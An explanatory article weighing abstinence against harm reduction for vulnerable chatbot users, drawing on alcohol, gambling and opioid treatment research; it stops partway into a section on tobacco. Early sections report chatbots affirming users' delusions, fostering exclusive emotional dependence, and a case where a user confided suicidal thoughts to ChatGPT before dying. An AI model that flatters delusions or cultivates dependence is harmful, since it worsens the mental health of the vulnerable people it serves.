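# Harm reduction and abstinence in the design of AI chat assistants for vulnerable users

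## The two treatment goals and the chatbot users they concern

An AI chat assistant, or chatbot, is software that holds a conversation in ordinary language. The best known is OpenAI's ChatGPT. A small share of users come to depend on a chatbot for company, or get worse during long conversations with it. Companies and lawmakers can either cut these people off or help them keep using the product with less risk. Clinicians who treat alcohol, drug and gambling problems have argued over the same choice for decades and have run trials on it. Most of the useful vocabulary comes from them.

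### Abstinence, moderation and harm reduction

An abstinence goal is to stop a behaviour or the use of a substance completely, as when a person with a drinking problem sets out never to drink again. A moderation goal is to continue at a level that causes little or no harm. *Harm Reduction as an Alcohol-Prevention Strategy* (Single, 1996) describes treatment programmes with a moderation goal, which train people to control their drinking instead of giving it up. These programmes generally take drinkers who have begun to have trouble with work or health, but not those who are severely dependent. There has been a long and often bitter dispute over whether controlled drinking is a sound aim at all.

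Harm reduction means lowering the damage a behaviour does without requiring that it stop. It is easy to confuse with moderation, which sets a level of use, such as a number of drinks a week. Harm reduction may leave that level unchanged. Single's best example is that some Scottish pubs brought in glasses that crumble into fine particles when they break. Customers could drink as much as before, but nobody in a bar fight could smash a glass and use the shards as a weapon.

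Another of Single's cases is from Edmonton, Alberta, where the provincial liquor board gave a downtown store special early hours to discourage severely dependent people from drinking shoe polish and other potentially lethal products. People were expected to drink more ordinary alcohol as a result, so the policy would fail under a moderation goal, but it would succeed under harm reduction if fewer people poisoned themselves. The case also illustrates displacement, a problem for any restriction, in which people who are kept from one product turn to another. For example, someone who cannot get into a chatbot with good safeguards can open an account on one with none.

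Harm reduction grew out of the AIDS epidemic. Zero tolerance, the prevailing view of illicit drugs, held that any use was harmful and had to stop. A fairly small group of public health specialists wanted above all to slow the spread of HIV among people who injected drugs, so they exchanged used needles for new ones and gave out bleach kits for cleaning needles. Abstinence could still be the eventual aim, but the programmes did not require it first. They developed furthest in Britain, the Netherlands and other parts of Europe, and later in Australia. Canada's needle exchanges started unofficially in 1987, and within a decade the country had more than 200. Single cites evaluations as evidence that such programmes slowed disease without raising drug use in the general population, though he complains that "harm reduction" had no agreed definition even as governments were adopting it.

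Single's article contains one more result that matters for chatbots, because it concerns what to measure. A 1993 Canadian survey asked drinkers whether alcohol had damaged their health, work, finances, happiness or relationships in the past year. Among people who averaged less than one drink a week but had drunk five or more at a sitting at least seven times that year, 17% reported a problem. Among people who averaged more than seven drinks a week but never had five at once, the figure was 7%. So the number of binges was a better guide to trouble than the total amount. (This holds for acute problems. Years of heavy drinking still cause cirrhosis, as Single points out.)

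An average of daily chatbot use could mislead in the same way. OpenAI's first report on teenage users, which Geo News covered in *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), gave a reassuring average of under 15 minutes a day, but also said that less than 2% of teens talk to ChatGPT for more than three hours straight. The second figure is closer to a count of binges. A three-hour conversation isn't necessarily harmful, since a teenager might spend it revising for an exam, but a company that tracked only the average would never find out whether such conversations were harmful.

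### Four groups of at-risk users

An at-risk user is a person whose age, mental state or pattern of use makes harm from a chatbot more likely. The term covers people with very little in common, and a response that helps some could plausibly hurt others.

People are emotionally dependent on a chatbot when they rely on it for emotional needs, feel distress when it is unavailable, and suffer harm in the rest of their lives. Whether this dependence is also an addiction is unsettled. OpenAI calls something similar "emotional reliance". *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes the warning sign as an exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of the person's relationships, well-being or obligations.

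More is known about how such attachments form than about how common they are. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) sorts 695 incidents involving AI systems by type of failure and classifies 54 as unhealthy emotional and cognitive dependency. In 49 of those 54, the system had little autonomy. People had mostly just confided in it or consulted it, and repeated conversation was enough for their reliance to grow as it replaced other people they might have turned to. These incidents are not a representative sample, so they can't show how common dependence is, and the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the evidence on AI companions and emotional dependence as mixed. A moderation goal at least makes sense on its face for this group, because the problem relates to how much of a person's life the chatbot takes up, which can be reduced gradually.

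Limiting time with a chatbot makes much less sense for people whose delusions it reinforces, because the problem is in the replies. CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* describes how delusions can take hold when a chatbot meets grandiose, paranoid or imaginary ideas with affirmation or encouragement. Bengio and colleagues are more guarded, and suggest that chatbots might amplify delusional thinking in people who are already vulnerable. Spending one hour a day with a chatbot that agrees the neighbours are spies is not obviously safer than spending three. Such a person needs the chatbot to stop agreeing with the delusion, which could mean changing its replies or ending the conversation.

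For people in suicidal crisis, the danger can be a matter of hours, so a gradual plan may come too late. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former health policy analyst who told a chatbot about suicidal thoughts that she was not then sharing with her therapist, her parents or her best friend. Her case supports both sides of the argument. If the chatbot had refused to continue, she would have lost a place where she was speaking openly, but it kept talking with her and she still died. Her mother knew about her sleeplessness and anxiety, and by Thanksgiving of 2024 about her depression, but not about the suicidal thoughts she was sharing with the chatbot.

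Ni and Yang (2025) argue in *Even GPT Can Reject Me* that when a safety rule abruptly ends an emotional conversation, a distressed person may feel rejected or ashamed and become less willing to seek help anywhere. They compare such a refusal to a therapist dropping a client without warning, which the profession's ethics forbid. The comparison is suggestive, but it rests on theory and a few users' accounts. Ni and Yang acknowledge that they present no new data, and they offer their proposal for a gentler, staged ending as a hypothesis to test.

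Minors are at-risk users because of their age alone. They are therefore the one group for which a company can set a rule in advance, and the one where the argument between abstinence and continued use is already public. In August 2026 OpenAI launched a separate version of ChatGPT for them. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the company automatically places users in this version if they give an age from 13 to 17 or if its software estimates that they are under 18. The teen version should not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings.

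Seven weeks later the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18. The institute, part of the American non-profit Common Sense Media, had tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. It found that some protections held, including the refusal of explicit sexual role-play, but others failed. It wants OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until the company can offer them something safe, which is a provisional abstinence goal for a whole age group.

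Part of the disagreement is factual. The institute's testers discussed suicide, self-harm and disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account, and the parent received no alerts. OpenAI told reporters that the link can take hours to become active and that most of the testing may have ended before then. According to Geo News, Common Sense Media replied that some accounts had been live long enough, and that alerts came only on accounts that already had weeks of sensitive conversations.

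The four groups overlap. A fifteen-year-old, for example, can be both emotionally dependent and suicidal. They are still worth separating, as OpenAI does in its safety testing, which uses one set of test conversations for emotional reliance and another for delusions, psychosis and mania. The right reply is not always clear, even to professionals. When OpenAI had psychiatrists and psychologists judge whether its models' replies in such conversations were desirable, they agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time.

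### How many people this involves

In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of the share of weekly ChatGPT users who show each of three kinds of warning sign. The technology newsletter Platformer converted the shares into numbers of people, using the 800 million weekly users that ChatGPT had then. OpenAI appears not to have updated the shares since, but ChatGPT has grown. OpenAI's *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI*, from October 2026, reports 1.2 billion users, and the investment research firm Sacra quotes an OpenAI product lead describing that as a weekly figure. The last column below is a projection that applies the old shares to the new total, so it holds only if the shares have stayed the same.

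| Warning sign in a given week | Share of users | People at 800 million users | People at 1.2 billion users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 840,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
| Possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |

The rows do not add up to a total because some people show more than one sign. OpenAI warns that, with events this rare, a small change in how it measures them can change the numbers a lot, and that catching a useful number of real cases means accepting some false alarms.

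More importantly, the table doesn't show cause. Any population of a billion people has many who are psychotic or suicidal, and the table includes them whether ChatGPT made them worse, helped them or made no difference. The 0.07%, for instance, is not the share of users whose delusions ChatGPT reinforced, which nobody has published. The table does give a rough idea of how many people each week have a conversation in which the product's response might matter a great deal. It covers only one company's product and has no row for minors.

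### Four responses, from least to most restrictive

A company that believes it has found an at-risk user can do four broad kinds of thing. Beginning with the least restrictive:

1. Guided continued use keeps the conversation open while changing what the assistant does, with a plan to lower risk.
2. A session limit is a reminder, pause or cap triggered by the length or amount of use.
3. A mode restriction keeps access open but removes some functions, such as romantic role-play, memory or a particular model.
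4. A lockout ends a person's access, for a period or for good, whether the person or the company chooses it.

ChatGPT already has elements of each. In one of OpenAI's published sample replies, a user says they would rather talk to an AI than to real people. The model thanks them, says it is there to add to what people give them, not replace it, and asks what makes these conversations easier. This is only the beginning of guided continued use, because there is no plan. The teen version has break reminders, which are session limits, and a ban on romantic language, which is a mode restriction. Its Quiet Hours, set by a parent, amount to a short daily lockout.

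The order is rough. A reminder that the user can dismiss with a tap is less demanding than an assistant that keeps steering the conversation back to a plan. A mode restriction that looks minor to an engineer can be severe for the user. Someone who has spent a year talking to one model that remembers everything they told it may experience its removal as a bereavement, even though their account still works. Losing the features through which a user kept up a relationship with a chatbot is called relational discontinuity.

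A company can also pursue either goal with mild or strict restrictions. Guided continued use could include a taper, which is a planned step-by-step reduction in use. A taper that ends at zero would pursue abstinence by the gentlest available means. Quiet Hours shut a teenager out completely for part of the day, but the goal is moderate use during the rest of it. For each group of at-risk users, a company therefore has to choose both a goal and how much to restrict use to reach it, and it can get either choice wrong.

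Addiction treatment has evidence on both abstinence and harm reduction, drawn from people who had problems with alcohol, drugs or gambling. Unlike these, a chatbot replies to its users and can change its behaviour when they are in trouble. Which at-risk users would do better to stop using chatbots altogether, and which would do better to continue with less harm? How much of what clinicians have learned still applies to chatbots?

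## When moderated drinking or gambling succeeds and when it fails

Many people who recover from a drinking problem still drink. In 2000 the psychologists Mark and Linda Sobell and a colleague reviewed studies of people who had recovered without treatment or self-help groups. According to the Society for the Study of Addiction, a British learned society, about 40% of the recoveries from alcohol problems involved low-risk drinking, and the rest involved abstinence. People who recover on their own may have had milder problems, so this finding doesn't show that clinics should help their patients aim for moderation. Researchers have argued about whether clinics should do so for fifty years, and their worst dispute was over an earlier study by the Sobells.

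### The Sobells' trial

Ashton's history of the controversy, *'Dangerous data'*, describes how, in 1970, the Sobells recruited 70 men who had voluntarily entered Patton State Hospital in California for treatment of alcohol dependence. All the men had withdrawal symptoms when they stopped drinking and had lost control of how much they drank. Staff decided that 30 of them should aim for abstinence and 40 for controlled drinking. They chose men for controlled drinking mainly because they wanted it, had managed it before and had a supportive home to return to. A coin toss then decided whether each man got the hospital's usual treatment, which aimed at abstinence, or a new programme built around the goal staff had chosen for him.

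In the new programme the men drank in a mock bar inside the hospital. Those aiming for abstinence got an electric shock if they drank at all, and those aiming for controlled drinking got one if they went over the limits. The men also watched videos of themselves drunk and practised avoiding or handling the situations in which they usually drank too much.

The Sobells counted a day as good if a man neither drank heavily nor spent it in hospital or prison because of drinking. Among the 40 men picked for controlled drinking, the share of good days was as follows:

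| Year after discharge | New programme, aiming for controlled drinking | Usual treatment, aiming for abstinence |
|---|---|---|
| First | 70% | 35% |
| Second | 85% | 42% |
| Third | 95% | 75% |

The third-year figures come from a different team, led by Glenn Caddy, and count only days free of heavy drinking. They cover just 13 of the 20 men trained in controlled drinking. But Caddy's interviewers did not know which treatment each man had received, whereas the Sobells' interviewer did and could have unintentionally influenced the answers.

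Sobell and Sobell (1973), in *Individualized Behavior Therapy for Alcoholics*, concluded that some "alcoholics" can learn to control their drinking and maintain that control. Their standard of control was generous. A man could drink nine ounces of whisky (about 90 grams of alcohol) in an evening without counting as drunk, as long as he didn't do it more than two days in a row.

More importantly, the trial did not separate the effect of the goal from that of the treatment, because the men in the table's two columns differed in both. Nobody whom the staff had picked for controlled drinking got the new programme with an abstinence goal, so the Sobells couldn't tell whether these men would have done even better that way. Among the men picked for abstinence, 87% of those in the new programme avoided heavy drinking most of the time, compared with 27% of those in the usual treatment. The new programme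 had better results than the usual treatment under either goal, which suggests that the training mattered more than the goal.

### The ten-year follow-up and the inquiries

Mary Pendery, a psychologist who ran an abstinence-oriented alcoholism unit in San Diego, did not believe the results. With Irving Maltzman and Jolyon West she tracked down the men whom the Sobells had trained in controlled drinking. Pendery, Maltzman and West (1982), in *Controlled Drinking by Alcoholics*, reported that most of them had failed to drink safely from the outset, and that the majority were back in hospital for alcoholism treatment within a year. After ten years, the 20 men had fared as follows:

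- One had kept up controlled drinking, and he had apparently never had withdrawal symptoms.
- Eight still drank excessively, all the time or on and off.
- Six had given up on controlled drinking and become abstinent.
- Four had died from alcohol-related causes.
- One was missing. About a year after leaving the project he had been certified as gravely disabled by drink.

Maltzman told the *New York Times* that the original study was fraud "beyond any reasonable doubt". In March 1983 the television programme *60 Minutes* toured the graves of the four dead men.

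Pendery and her colleagues also followed up the men who got the usual treatment but left them out of the comparison. They wrote that their question was whether controlled drinking is a desirable goal in itself, and that everyone already agreed the comparison group had fared badly. Ashton objects that a treatment is desirable only relative to the alternatives, and the deaths show why he is right. Four of the men trained in controlled drinking had died, but the Sobells found that six of the comparison men had died too, and somewhat sooner. Ashton takes this to mean that the training, if anything, prevented early deaths. A difference of two deaths between such small groups can't support that, but it does mean that the four deaths alone were not evidence against the training.

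Five sets of investigators or judges considered the charges. *Moratorium on Maltzman* (Sobell and Sobell, 1989) gives the couple's own, partisan account. A committee of four academics, appointed by the Sobells' employer in Toronto, spent five months with the original records and found no reasonable cause to doubt the couple's integrity. An investigator for the US Congress found no evidence of invented data. A panel of US health officials found none either, though its review was limited. In 1987, a California judge dismissed a lawsuit by former patients.

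The Sobells had to admit one error. They had written that they contacted every man every three to four weeks for two years, which would mean at least 24 contacts each, but the Toronto committee counted an average of about 15. The ethics committee of the American Psychological Association found no convincing evidence that this error affected the conclusions.

None of these inquiries was meant to judge whether the trial was good science, but the Toronto committee did check the critics' record of each man's hospital stays against the Sobells' data, and the two matched. So both reports can be true. The men trained in controlled drinking did better than the men in the usual treatment for at least three years, but hardly any of them was a controlled drinker after ten. For a physically dependent man in 1970, the new programme offered better prospects than the hospital's usual care, though lasting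 moderation was still unlikely.

### Trials that compared the two goals

In *Controlled drinking* (2021), Henssler, Müller and colleagues published the first meta-analysis comparing adults who aimed for controlled drinking with adults who aimed for abstinence. They searched for every controlled study that made this comparison and found 22, with 4,204 patients. They counted as a success anyone who was drinking within low-risk limits or not drinking at all at follow-up. Counting only abstinence as success would have favoured the patients who were aiming for it.

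Their main measure is the odds ratio, which divides the odds of success under a moderation goal by the odds under an abstinence goal. A ratio above 1 favours moderation.

| Studies pooled | Number of studies | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals assigned at random | 2 | 1.32 | 0.51–3.39 |
| Goals not assigned at random | 12 | 0.60 | 0.40–0.90 |
| Not random, but with set drinking limits and treatment that matched the goal | 8 | 0.79 | 0.40–1.56 |
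| Not random, with matched treatment and a lower risk of bias | 5 | 0.98 | 0.44–2.20 |
| Follow-up of two years or more | 4 | 1.49 | 0.78–2.85 |

Five of the 22 studies assigned goals at random, but only two of those, with 94 patients between them, reported the main outcome. The interval in the top row is so wide that a moderation goal could halve the odds of success or triple them. Henssler and colleagues write that the randomised trials point to equal efficacy, but they also call the case still open, which is more accurate.

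The 12 larger studies favour abstinence, but the gap between abstinence and moderation narrows when patients who wanted to moderate their drinking received treatment designed for that goal. In many of the studies, these patients received either no treatment or treatment designed for abstinence. With matched treatment, 36% of the moderation group and 40% of the abstinence group reached low-risk drinking. The intervals overlap considerably, so this pattern is suggestive at best.

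Across all the studies, about 58% of patients substantially cut their drinking, whether they aimed for abstinence or moderation. The clearest difference was that 21% of those aiming for abstinence stayed completely abstinent, compared with 10% of those aiming for moderation. For a patient with a condition that makes any drinking dangerous, that difference may matter more than all the others.

The weakness of the larger studies is that patients mostly chose their own goals, and people who choose abstinence differ from people who don't. UKATT, Britain's largest alcohol treatment trial, had 742 patients, 54% of whom initially aimed for abstinence. According to the Society for the Study of Addiction, these patients were drinking more intensely than the others, had worse problems and were more isolated, which would make abstinence look less effective than it is. But they were also more motivated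 and more confident about resisting drink, which would make abstinence look more effective than it is. Researchers can adjust for the differences they measured, but nobody knows whether the unmeasured ones bias the comparison for or against abstinence. The two groups in UKATT were doing about equally well after a year.

A Canadian trial from 1984, one of the two in the table's top row, avoided this problem by assigning the goal. It assigned 35 problem drinkers to abstinence and 35 to moderation, and the only other difference was that the moderation group could have training in controlled drinking. In the abstinence group, 23 people rejected the goal or had reservations about it, compared with five in the moderation group. In the six months after treatment, most people in both groups drank moderately, and only 7% of the abstinence group abstained. Few of these patients were severely affected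 by their drinking, so the result is weak evidence about people who are.

### What self-control training involves

The best-known treatment with a moderation goal is Behavioral Self-Control Training. Ingesson-Hammarberg, Jayaram-Lindström and Hammarberg (2024), in *Predictors of treatment outcome for individuals with alcohol use disorder*, tested a five-session version at three clinics in Stockholm. It covers four things, with homework between sessions:

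1. Patients set a specific goal, such as a maximum number of drinks per day or per week, and work on their reasons for changing.
2. They identify the situations in which they are likely to drink too much.
3. They learn skills for drinking less on the days they drink, and for adding days without alcohol.
4. They plan how to keep their drinking down once treatment ends.

The comparison was Motivational Enhancement Therapy, a four-session treatment that starts with feedback on the patient's drinking, then uses interviews to strengthen their motivation. Patients choose their own goal but get no specific guidance on how to reach it, which some later complained about.

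All 250 people in the trial wanted to control their drinking. They averaged about 22 standard drinks a week, and the aim was to get below ten. (A Swedish standard drink contains 12 grams of alcohol, so the nine ounces of whisky that the Sobells would have accepted in one evening equals 7.5 standard drinks.) After a year, an estimated 57% of the self-control group drank fewer than ten a week, compared with 44% of the motivational group.

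That result is fragile. It only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.048) and depends on adjusting for sex and estimating results for the 27% of people who missed the follow-up. With neither step, the figures were 52% and 46%. Average weekly drinking fell by about nine drinks after either short course, and practical training may have helped a few more people get below the limit. There was no untreated group, so some of the drop might have happened anyway.

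Ingesson-Hammarberg and colleagues also tried to predict who would succeed. In their table, none of the 18 factors they tested, including motivation, craving, depression, severity and age, significantly predicted controlled drinking a year later, although their abstract states that lighter drinking at the start did. Starting consumption predicted how much people drank a year later, but the model explained only 12% of the variation. People who had fewer symptoms or felt less out of control at the start had fewer symptoms at the end. These results would not let a clinician tell which of two patients was the better candidate.

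### Relapse after recovery

The evidence against moderation that looks strongest comes from people who had already recovered. *Rates and Correlates of Relapse Among Individuals in Remission From DSM-IV Alcohol Dependence* (Dawson, Goldstein and Grant, 2007) used NESARC, a national survey of American adults. The study followed up 1,772 people who had once been dependent on alcohol but had no symptoms at a first interview three years earlier.

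| Drinking at the first interview | Any symptom had returned | Dependence had returned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.3% | 2.9% |
| Low-risk | 27.2% | 4.0% |
| Above low-risk limits | 51.0% | 10.2% |

Symptoms came back almost four times as often among low-risk drinkers as among abstainers, but the gap for full dependence was much smaller. Someone who has stayed well for some time and drinks a little is therefore quite likely to have some symptoms again, but unlikely to become dependent again within three years. People who drink above the low-risk limits are clearly at the greatest risk, even if they currently feel fine.

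These figures cannot show what would happen if a clinic gave its patients one goal or the other, because nobody assigned these people to drink or abstain. An abstainer might have stopped ten years earlier, joined a mutual-aid group and lost touch with old drinking friends, and any of these could have prevented a relapse. The table also groups people by what they were doing rather than by their goal, so someone who had sworn off drink and then slipped would appear as a drinker. The study included only people who were already well, so it leaves out those who tried moderation or abstinence and failed before the first interview.

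### Who does well with a moderation goal

Clinicians have long been fairly settled on which patients suit controlled drinking. Rao and Kumar (2008), in *Agenda for specialty section in addiction medicine*, suggest it for young, socially stable people with short and less severe drinking histories, and consider it a good sign if the patient believes the goal is achievable. This is a clinical opinion, and parts of it have held up better than others.

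According to *Zero tolerance for 0%*, the clinical consensus until recently was that a return to moderate drinking becomes less likely as dependence gets worse. The best support comes from Katie Witkiewitz and colleagues, who pooled data on 3,851 patients from three large trials, UKATT and the American trials MATCH and COMBINE. Patients who managed low-risk drinking during treatment tended to be less dependent and to have drunk less beforehand. However, Henssler and colleagues found no sign that severity changed which goal worked better. Their odds ratio was 0.61 in studies of only dependent patients, almost the same as in the larger group of studies where goals were not assigned at random.

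The two findings can both be true, because a severely dependent patient who is unlikely to succeed at drinking moderately may be just as unlikely to succeed at stopping. But I², a measure of how much results vary between studies, was high in Henssler's analysis, and comparing whole studies is a crude way to find out which individuals benefit. The trials also excluded some of the sickest people. The Stockholm clinics, for example, turned away anyone whose drinking posed a significant physical risk, such as people with clearly raised liver enzymes. Severe dependence is therefore a good reason for caution, but the evidence doesn't justify treating it as an automatic bar to moderation.

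Letting people choose their own goal most clearly affects whether they accept treatment at all. *Novel medications for problematic alcohol use* (Heilig, Witkiewitz and colleagues, 2024) reports that only 37% of the 1,383 people in COMBINE, a trial of medication for alcohol dependence, wanted complete and permanent abstinence. A clinic that insisted on it would have put the rest in the same position as the 23 unhappy Canadians. Dropouts also tended to be more common in the abstinence groups that Henssler and colleagues studied. There is much less evidence that choosing a goal makes a person better at reaching it. In the pooled analysis of the three large trials, patients' goals, where recorded, had no substantial link with successful low-risk drinking.

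Patients also change their goals. In one study in the meta-analysis, 89% of patients who started with an abstinence goal kept it, compared with 51% of those who started with controlled drinking. A Swiss study from 2018 found the opposite pattern, with 31% of patients switching from abstinence to controlled drinking and 12% switching from controlled drinking to abstinence. A goal set in the first session is evidently a poor guide to where a patient will be in a year, so treatment needs some way to revise it. Six of the Sobells' 20 men became abstinent after trying to control their drinking, and it would be odd to count them all as failures.

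**Belief that control is possible** has the weakest support of the four, although earlier reviews listed it as a good sign. In Stockholm, people's confidence in their ability to change did not predict who reached controlled drinking. *The predictive value of participant subgroups in a temporary alcohol abstinence challenge* (Kools, Rozema and colleagues, 2025) followed 1,800 Dutch people who gave up alcohol for January. About 75% of the group with the most control over their drinking lasted the month, against 52% of those with the least, but these groupings did little to predict who had cut down eight months later. Feeling in control therefore predicted completing a month of abstinence, which is nearly the opposite of what would support the theory. However, most participants were not patients, and just over half of those who filled in the first questionnaire did not complete the second.

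Critics of moderation also worry that people's belief that they can control their drinking or gambling is a symptom of the problem. They made this argument against Moderation Management, an American self-help group for problem drinkers who were not dependent. *A Research-Based Analysis of the Moderation Management Controversy* recounts how the dispute grew more bitter after the group's founder, Audrey Kishline, killed two people in a car crash while severely intoxicated. By then she had left the group and joined Alcoholics Anonymous, which teaches abstinence. Either side can cite her case, but it doesn't show how often either approach fails.

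**Social stability.** In the pooled trials, patients with fewer heavy drinkers among their friends did better at low-risk drinking, as did those with less depression. Income, education and employment made no substantial difference. The Stockholm trial can't add much here, because it required stable housing and more than three-quarters of its participants had jobs. The Sobells argued in 1995 that severely dependent people may fail at moderation because they tend to have poor support and job prospects, not because of the dependence itself. If they were right, improving a person's circumstances could make moderation possible later, though nobody seems to have tested this directly.

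People with very little stability can benefit from harm reduction even if they aren't good candidates for moderation. Some services for homeless people with severe alcohol problems serve them measured drinks at set times, so they don't have to control the amount themselves, alongside housing, meals and medical care. A 2018 review found that participants had fewer encounters with the police and used health care more. This resembles the Edmonton liquor store's early opening hours, but with much more support.

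### Drinking less and living better

All the success rates so far are based on how much people drank, which is an imperfect guide to how they are doing. Witkiewitz's team grouped patients from MATCH three years after treatment by how much they drank and how well they were living. One group, 17% of the total, drank on more than two-thirds of days and heavily on about a quarter, yet its members were as satisfied with their lives and as psychologically healthy as a group that hardly drank. At one site, the researchers checked on 146 patients again after ten years. The frequent drinkers who had been living well still found their lives about as fulfilling as the light drinkers did, although they had more depression and anger. The worst off were people who had been doing badly at three years despite drinking fairly little.

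This is some of the best evidence for harm reduction as a goal in its own right. It does not show that heavy drinking is safe, since a person can feel fine for years while their liver gets worse, and most people who drank heavily in these trials were not living well. But a clinic that measured only alcohol consumption would have worried about the wrong people. Medicines regulators have moved some way towards this view and now accept reduced drinking as an outcome in drug trials.

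It also takes time to find out whether moderation has worked. *Predictors of Treatment Outcome for Alcoholics Treated by Individualized Behavior Therapy* (1980), an analysis of the Sobells' own patients, suggests that drinking settles into a lasting pattern one to two years after treatment. Most of the studies in Henssler's meta-analysis lasted a year or less.

### Controlled gambling

Gambling is a closer comparison for chatbot use than drinking because it involves no drug, but researchers have studied moderation much less in gamblers than in drinkers. In *Pathological Gambling Recovery in the Absence of Abstinence*, Slutske, Piasecki and colleagues (2010) surveyed a large group of Australian twins and identified those who had once had a serious gambling problem but no longer had symptoms. Most of them still gambled, though less than people with current problems. The Sobells found a similar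 pattern among drinkers who recovered without treatment. Both findings show that some people reach moderation, but not whether a therapist could have helped the others do so.

*Is Control a Viable Goal in the Treatment of Pathological Gambling?* (Ladouceur, Lachance and Fournier, 2009) tested cognitive behavioural therapy for pathological gamblers who wanted to control their gambling. More than half no longer met the diagnostic criteria when treatment ended, and many switched to an abstinence goal during treatment. The study had no group assigned to abstinence from the start, so it can't settle which goal is better, but it suggests that offering control need not stop people from deciding to quit.

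A drinker can count drinks, but a sensible plan for a gambler would need to cap both money and time, because someone who gambles only one evening a week can still lose their rent money that evening.

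## When stopping outright protects people and when it endangers them

Trials of drinking and gambling goals mostly measure whether people reach the goal. They provide less evidence about the effects of stopping, which differ enormously between drugs. A smoker who quits overnight can expect some weeks of craving and bad temper, while someone dependent on heroin who does the same is at high risk of dying soon afterwards.

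### Opioids: the danger of lost tolerance

Doctors use two opioids, methadone and buprenorphine, to treat people dependent on others such as heroin, morphine and fentanyl. In maintenance treatment, the patient takes one of the two every day, often for years, which prevents withdrawal and reduces craving. Detoxification takes the patient off opioids altogether, usually within days or weeks. Maintenance is a very pure form of harm reduction because the patient remains physically dependent on an opioid, but on a measured dose of a legal one.

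Around 2000, Sweden allowed methadone only for people with at least four years of documented heroin use and three failed attempts at abstinence. Kakko, Svanborg and colleagues (2003), in *1-year retention and social function after buprenorphine-assisted relapse prevention treatment*, recruited 40 people who did not qualify. Half took buprenorphine daily for a year. The other half took falling doses for six days, then a placebo. Everyone had group therapy, weekly counselling and urine tests three times a week.

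After a year, 75% of the maintenance group and none of the detoxification group were still in treatment. This measure favors maintenance, since a clinic that hands out an opioid gives people a reason to come back. But about 75% of the urine samples from those who stayed contained no illicit drugs, so most of them were also largely avoiding them. The trade publication BioWorld (2003) reported deaths in the detoxification (placebo) group and none in the maintenance (buprenorphine) group. A trial of 40 people is too small to measure death rates, though, and a larger one that withheld maintenance would be hard to justify now.

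The best evidence on deaths therefore comes from following patients as they enter and leave treatment. *Mortality risk during and after opioid substitution treatment* (Sordo, Barrio and colleagues, 2017) pooled 19 such studies, covering about 123,000 people on methadone and 16,000 on buprenorphine.

| Deaths per 1,000 people per year | In treatment | Out of treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Methadone, all causes | 11.3 | 36.1 |
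| Methadone, overdose only | 2.6 | 12.7 |
| Buprenorphine, all causes | 4.3 | 9.5 |
| Buprenorphine, overdose only (one study) | 1.4 | 4.6 |

The rows for the two medicines come from different groups of patients, so they don't show that buprenorphine is safer. The comparison that matters is between the columns, and a larger analysis supports it. *Association of opioid agonist treatment with all-cause mortality* (Santo, Clark and colleagues, 2021) pooled 36 studies of about 750,000 people and found that the death rate in treatment was a little under half the rate outside it. In the four weeks after people stopped treatment, the rate was six times higher than during treatment.

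Nobody assigned these people to stay or leave, and those who leave may already be doing badly. Sordo and colleagues looked at five methadone studies that adjusted for differences such as the severity of drug use, and the gap stayed the same or grew. But Santo and colleagues found that cancer deaths were 28% lower during treatment, which suggests some bias remains, since methadone does not treat cancer. Some of the benefit probably reflects who stays in treatment, or the other medical care patients get there. These factors less easily explain a sixfold peak in the first four weeks, although people do sometimes leave treatment in the middle of a crisis.

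Opioids suppress breathing. With repeated use the body becomes tolerant, so a person needs more of the drug to feel its effects and can survive doses that would kill a new user. *A conceptual model for understanding post-release opioid-related overdose risk* describes how any period of abstinence, voluntary or not, quickly removes this protection. A person who then returns to their old dose may stop breathing, which is why the weeks after release from prison are so dangerous.

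The same thing can happen to people who succeed in treatment. Strang, McCambridge and colleagues (2003), in *Loss of tolerance and overdose mortality after inpatient opiate detoxification*, followed 137 patients from a 28-day programme in London. They divided them by how much tolerance they had when they left:

| Patients | Number | Overdose deaths within four months |
|---|---|---|
| Left before finishing detoxification | 43 | 0 |
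| Finished detoxification but left the programme early | 57 | 0 |
| Finished both | 37 | 3 |

So all three overdose deaths were among the programme's successes. Three is a very small number, and Strang and colleagues called for urgent replication. A recent Ontario study, *Admissions to publicly-funded residential treatment for opioid use disorder*, also found that the danger is concentrated just after discharge. Opioid poisonings, fatal or not, were most common in the first two weeks after people left residential treatment. But unlike in Strang's study, people who completed their programme fared better than those who left early. In the four weeks after discharge, 2.0% of those who chose to leave early and 2.8% of those the programme expelled were poisoned. Someone who leaves after ten days may also have lost much of their tolerance, with less preparation for life outside.

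Tapering more slowly might be safer. Bozinoff, Men and colleagues (2022), in *Prescribing Characteristics Associated With Opioid Overdose Following Buprenorphine Taper*, studied 5,774 people in Ontario who tapered off buprenorphine. Those whose dose fell by no more than 2 mg a month had about 7 overdoses per 100 people per year afterwards, compared with about 17 among those whose dose fell by more than 4 mg a month. After adjustment for other differences, the slow group's risk was about a third lower. People who had been in treatment for over a year before the taper also did better. The total length of the taper made no clear difference, which suggests that the size and spacing of the dose cuts matter more.

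These patients and their doctors chose the pace, so the more stable patients may have been the ones who tapered slowly. Even with a taper, two-thirds of the whole group overdosed, went back into treatment or started another prescribed opioid within 18 months. The US National Academies' review *Medications for Opioid Use Disorder Save Lives* (2019) concludes that every study of tapering shows very high relapse rates and that maintenance with no set end is the safest option. *Patterns and Predictors of Heroin Use, Remission, and Psychiatric Health*, a study of an Australian cohort followed for up to 20 years, links detoxification on its own to poor long-term outcomes but recommends it as an entry to further treatment.

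### Tobacco: stopping at once is safe

Nicotine withdrawal is unpleasant but not fatal, and a former smoker can return to twenty cigarettes a day without an immediate risk of death. For smokers, the choice between stopping at once and cutting down first depends mainly on which works better.

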